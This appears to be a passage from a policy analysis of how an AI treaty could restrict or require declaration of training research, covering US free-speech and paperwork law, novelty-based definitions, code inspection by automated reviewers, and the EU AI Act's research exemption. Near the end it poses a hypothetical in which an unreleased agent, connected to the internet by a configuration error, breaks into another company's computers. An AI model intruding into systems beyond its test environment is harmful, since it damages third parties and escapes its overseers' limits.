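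Scher and colleagues cite nuclear secrecy as a precedent. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about making nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone produces it, even at a private company or university. But the courts have hardly tested this rule. In 1979 a judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after another newspaper published similar information, so the Supreme Court never ruled on it. The judge also had evidence of what hydrogen bombs do, whereas a government defending Article VIII would have to rely on forecasts.

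Whether American courts would uphold a ban on research would depend largely on how the law was written. Sunstein (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and the First Amendment*, stresses the difference between rules that depend on what people express and rules that don't. A limit on chips or training compute applies regardless of what a researcher says, while a ban on teaching or publishing a class of training methods depends directly on the subject. Courts generally uphold the second kind of rule only if it is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and it can fail because it restricts too much speech or too little. A definition of banned research that covers too much or too little could therefore be unconstitutional as well as impractical.

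A duty to declare would be easier to defend because researchers could still publish. Mark cites an appeals court decision upholding a rule that developers who market software that gives trading advice must register with a regulator. Registration is closer to a declaration than to a ban, although the rule concerned a commercial product.

American law would also slow changes to declaration forms. Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, an agency needs approval from the White House budget office before it puts identical questions to ten or more people. The steps Mark lists take up to 208 days before the office begins its final review, which can take another 60. An agency that changed its forms whenever research methods changed would have to repeat the process each time. Mark recommends that Congress exempt AI rules from the act, and the law that implements the treaty could include that exemption.

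### Defining research by novelty

In his June 2026 paper, Scher explains why the wording of a restriction affects verification. If a treaty prohibited all new training, software could look for it in the power and memory use of monitored chips, because training a model produces different patterns from running one. Most realistic restrictions would be harder to monitor this way. Under Article VIII, for instance, a banned optimizer and a permitted one might produce almost the same patterns, and the power records would not show that one was "dramatically" more efficient.

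Scher also suggests that inspectors review the code for training runs on monitored chips, to confirm that each method is either already known or irrelevant to frontier AI. The review is meant to catch a group that might discover a method on a small secret cluster, then need a large monitored cluster to train a full-size model. The unfamiliar method in its code would be evidence of hidden research.

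The draft treaty already includes such a check. Its technical body would keep a whitelist of approved techniques, and any training run large enough to require monitoring could use only those. A declaration treaty could use a similar list to decide what developers have to report:

> (1) The treaty's agency shall publish an inventory of known methods for training general-purpose models, with a description and sample code for each. (2) A developer that declares a training run shall describe every method it used to build the model, adjust its parameters or prepare its data, unless the method appears in the inventory or in a publication the developer can cite. (3) The agency shall add published methods every three months. It shall not add methods that developers have declared in confidence.

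This definition depends on whether a method is new, which an engineer can investigate by comparing code with a list. It requires no forecast or measurement of efficiency, and it would cover an entirely new approach to AI without naming it. The pharmaceutical company could use its method on molecules without reporting anything, but the first developer to use it in a large run for a general-purpose model would have to declare it, unless someone had already published it.

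Publishing research would end the duty to declare it, which would give companies a small reason to publish. That suits a treaty meant to keep governments informed, but it would not suit MIRI, which wants to stop dangerous methods from spreading.

The hardest word to define is "new". AdamW, for example, is a very small change to Adam. If every change of that size counted, a large laboratory might have to report thousands of edits. Limiting reports to substantial changes would require someone to decide which changes were substantial, and patent examiners can take years over comparable judgements. The agency could reduce the problem by publishing examples of changes too small to report.

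A review of the code would also miss advances that involve no new method. Hoffmann's division of compute between model size and training text was one of the two largest advances in Gundlach's account, but an inspector would have seen only familiar code with different numbers. Khatri's best recipe for reinforcement learning likewise consisted entirely of known methods. To cover such work, a treaty would have to count new combinations and settings as novel, which would make almost every training run count as novel research.

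Better training data pose the same problem, because a developer can use a standard method to produce an unusually good data set. Scher concedes that negotiators might find improvements in data hard to define. He suggests limits that are easier to check, such as a maximum share of AI-generated text.

Automated reviewers could do much of the comparison. In Scher's proposal, an AI would examine a company's code and report only whether it contained a new training method, so human inspectors would not see trade secrets. Inspectors would still have to confirm that the company had submitted the code it ran and that nobody had tricked the reviewer. Even a perfect review would cover only declared runs, so it would miss a group that ran both its experiments and its training on secret chips.

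### The European exemption for research

The EU's AI Act, by contrast, has to define research in order to exempt it. Article 2 excludes AI systems and models developed and used for the "sole purpose" of scientific research and development. It also excludes research, testing and development before a product goes on the market or into service, but the Act still covers testing in real-world conditions.

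The AI Act therefore gives a company a reason to call its work research, while Article VIII gives it a reason to call the same work an application. The AI Act would exempt both the university's optimizer study and a frontier laboratory's private comparison of the same optimizers. An exemption that broad in a research treaty would remove most of what the treaty is supposed to cover.

In 2026 a dispute arose over whether the exemption covers laboratories' tests of their own models. Suppose a laboratory tests an unreleased agent on what its staff believe is a simulated network, but a configuration error connects the agent to the internet and it breaks into another company's computers. The laboratory can argue that this was testing before release, which the Act excludes, and a regulator can reply that the agent was acting in the real world. The Act defines real-world testing as taking place outside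 a laboratory or simulated environment, which supports the regulator. But the definition also refers to testing a system for its intended purpose to gather data, and the laboratory never intended to test its agent on another company's computers.

Internal use is another borderline case. Under the Act, a company can put a system into service by using it itself. A laboratory that uses AI agents for its daily research has arguably done so, even if each experiment the agents run is still exempt as research.
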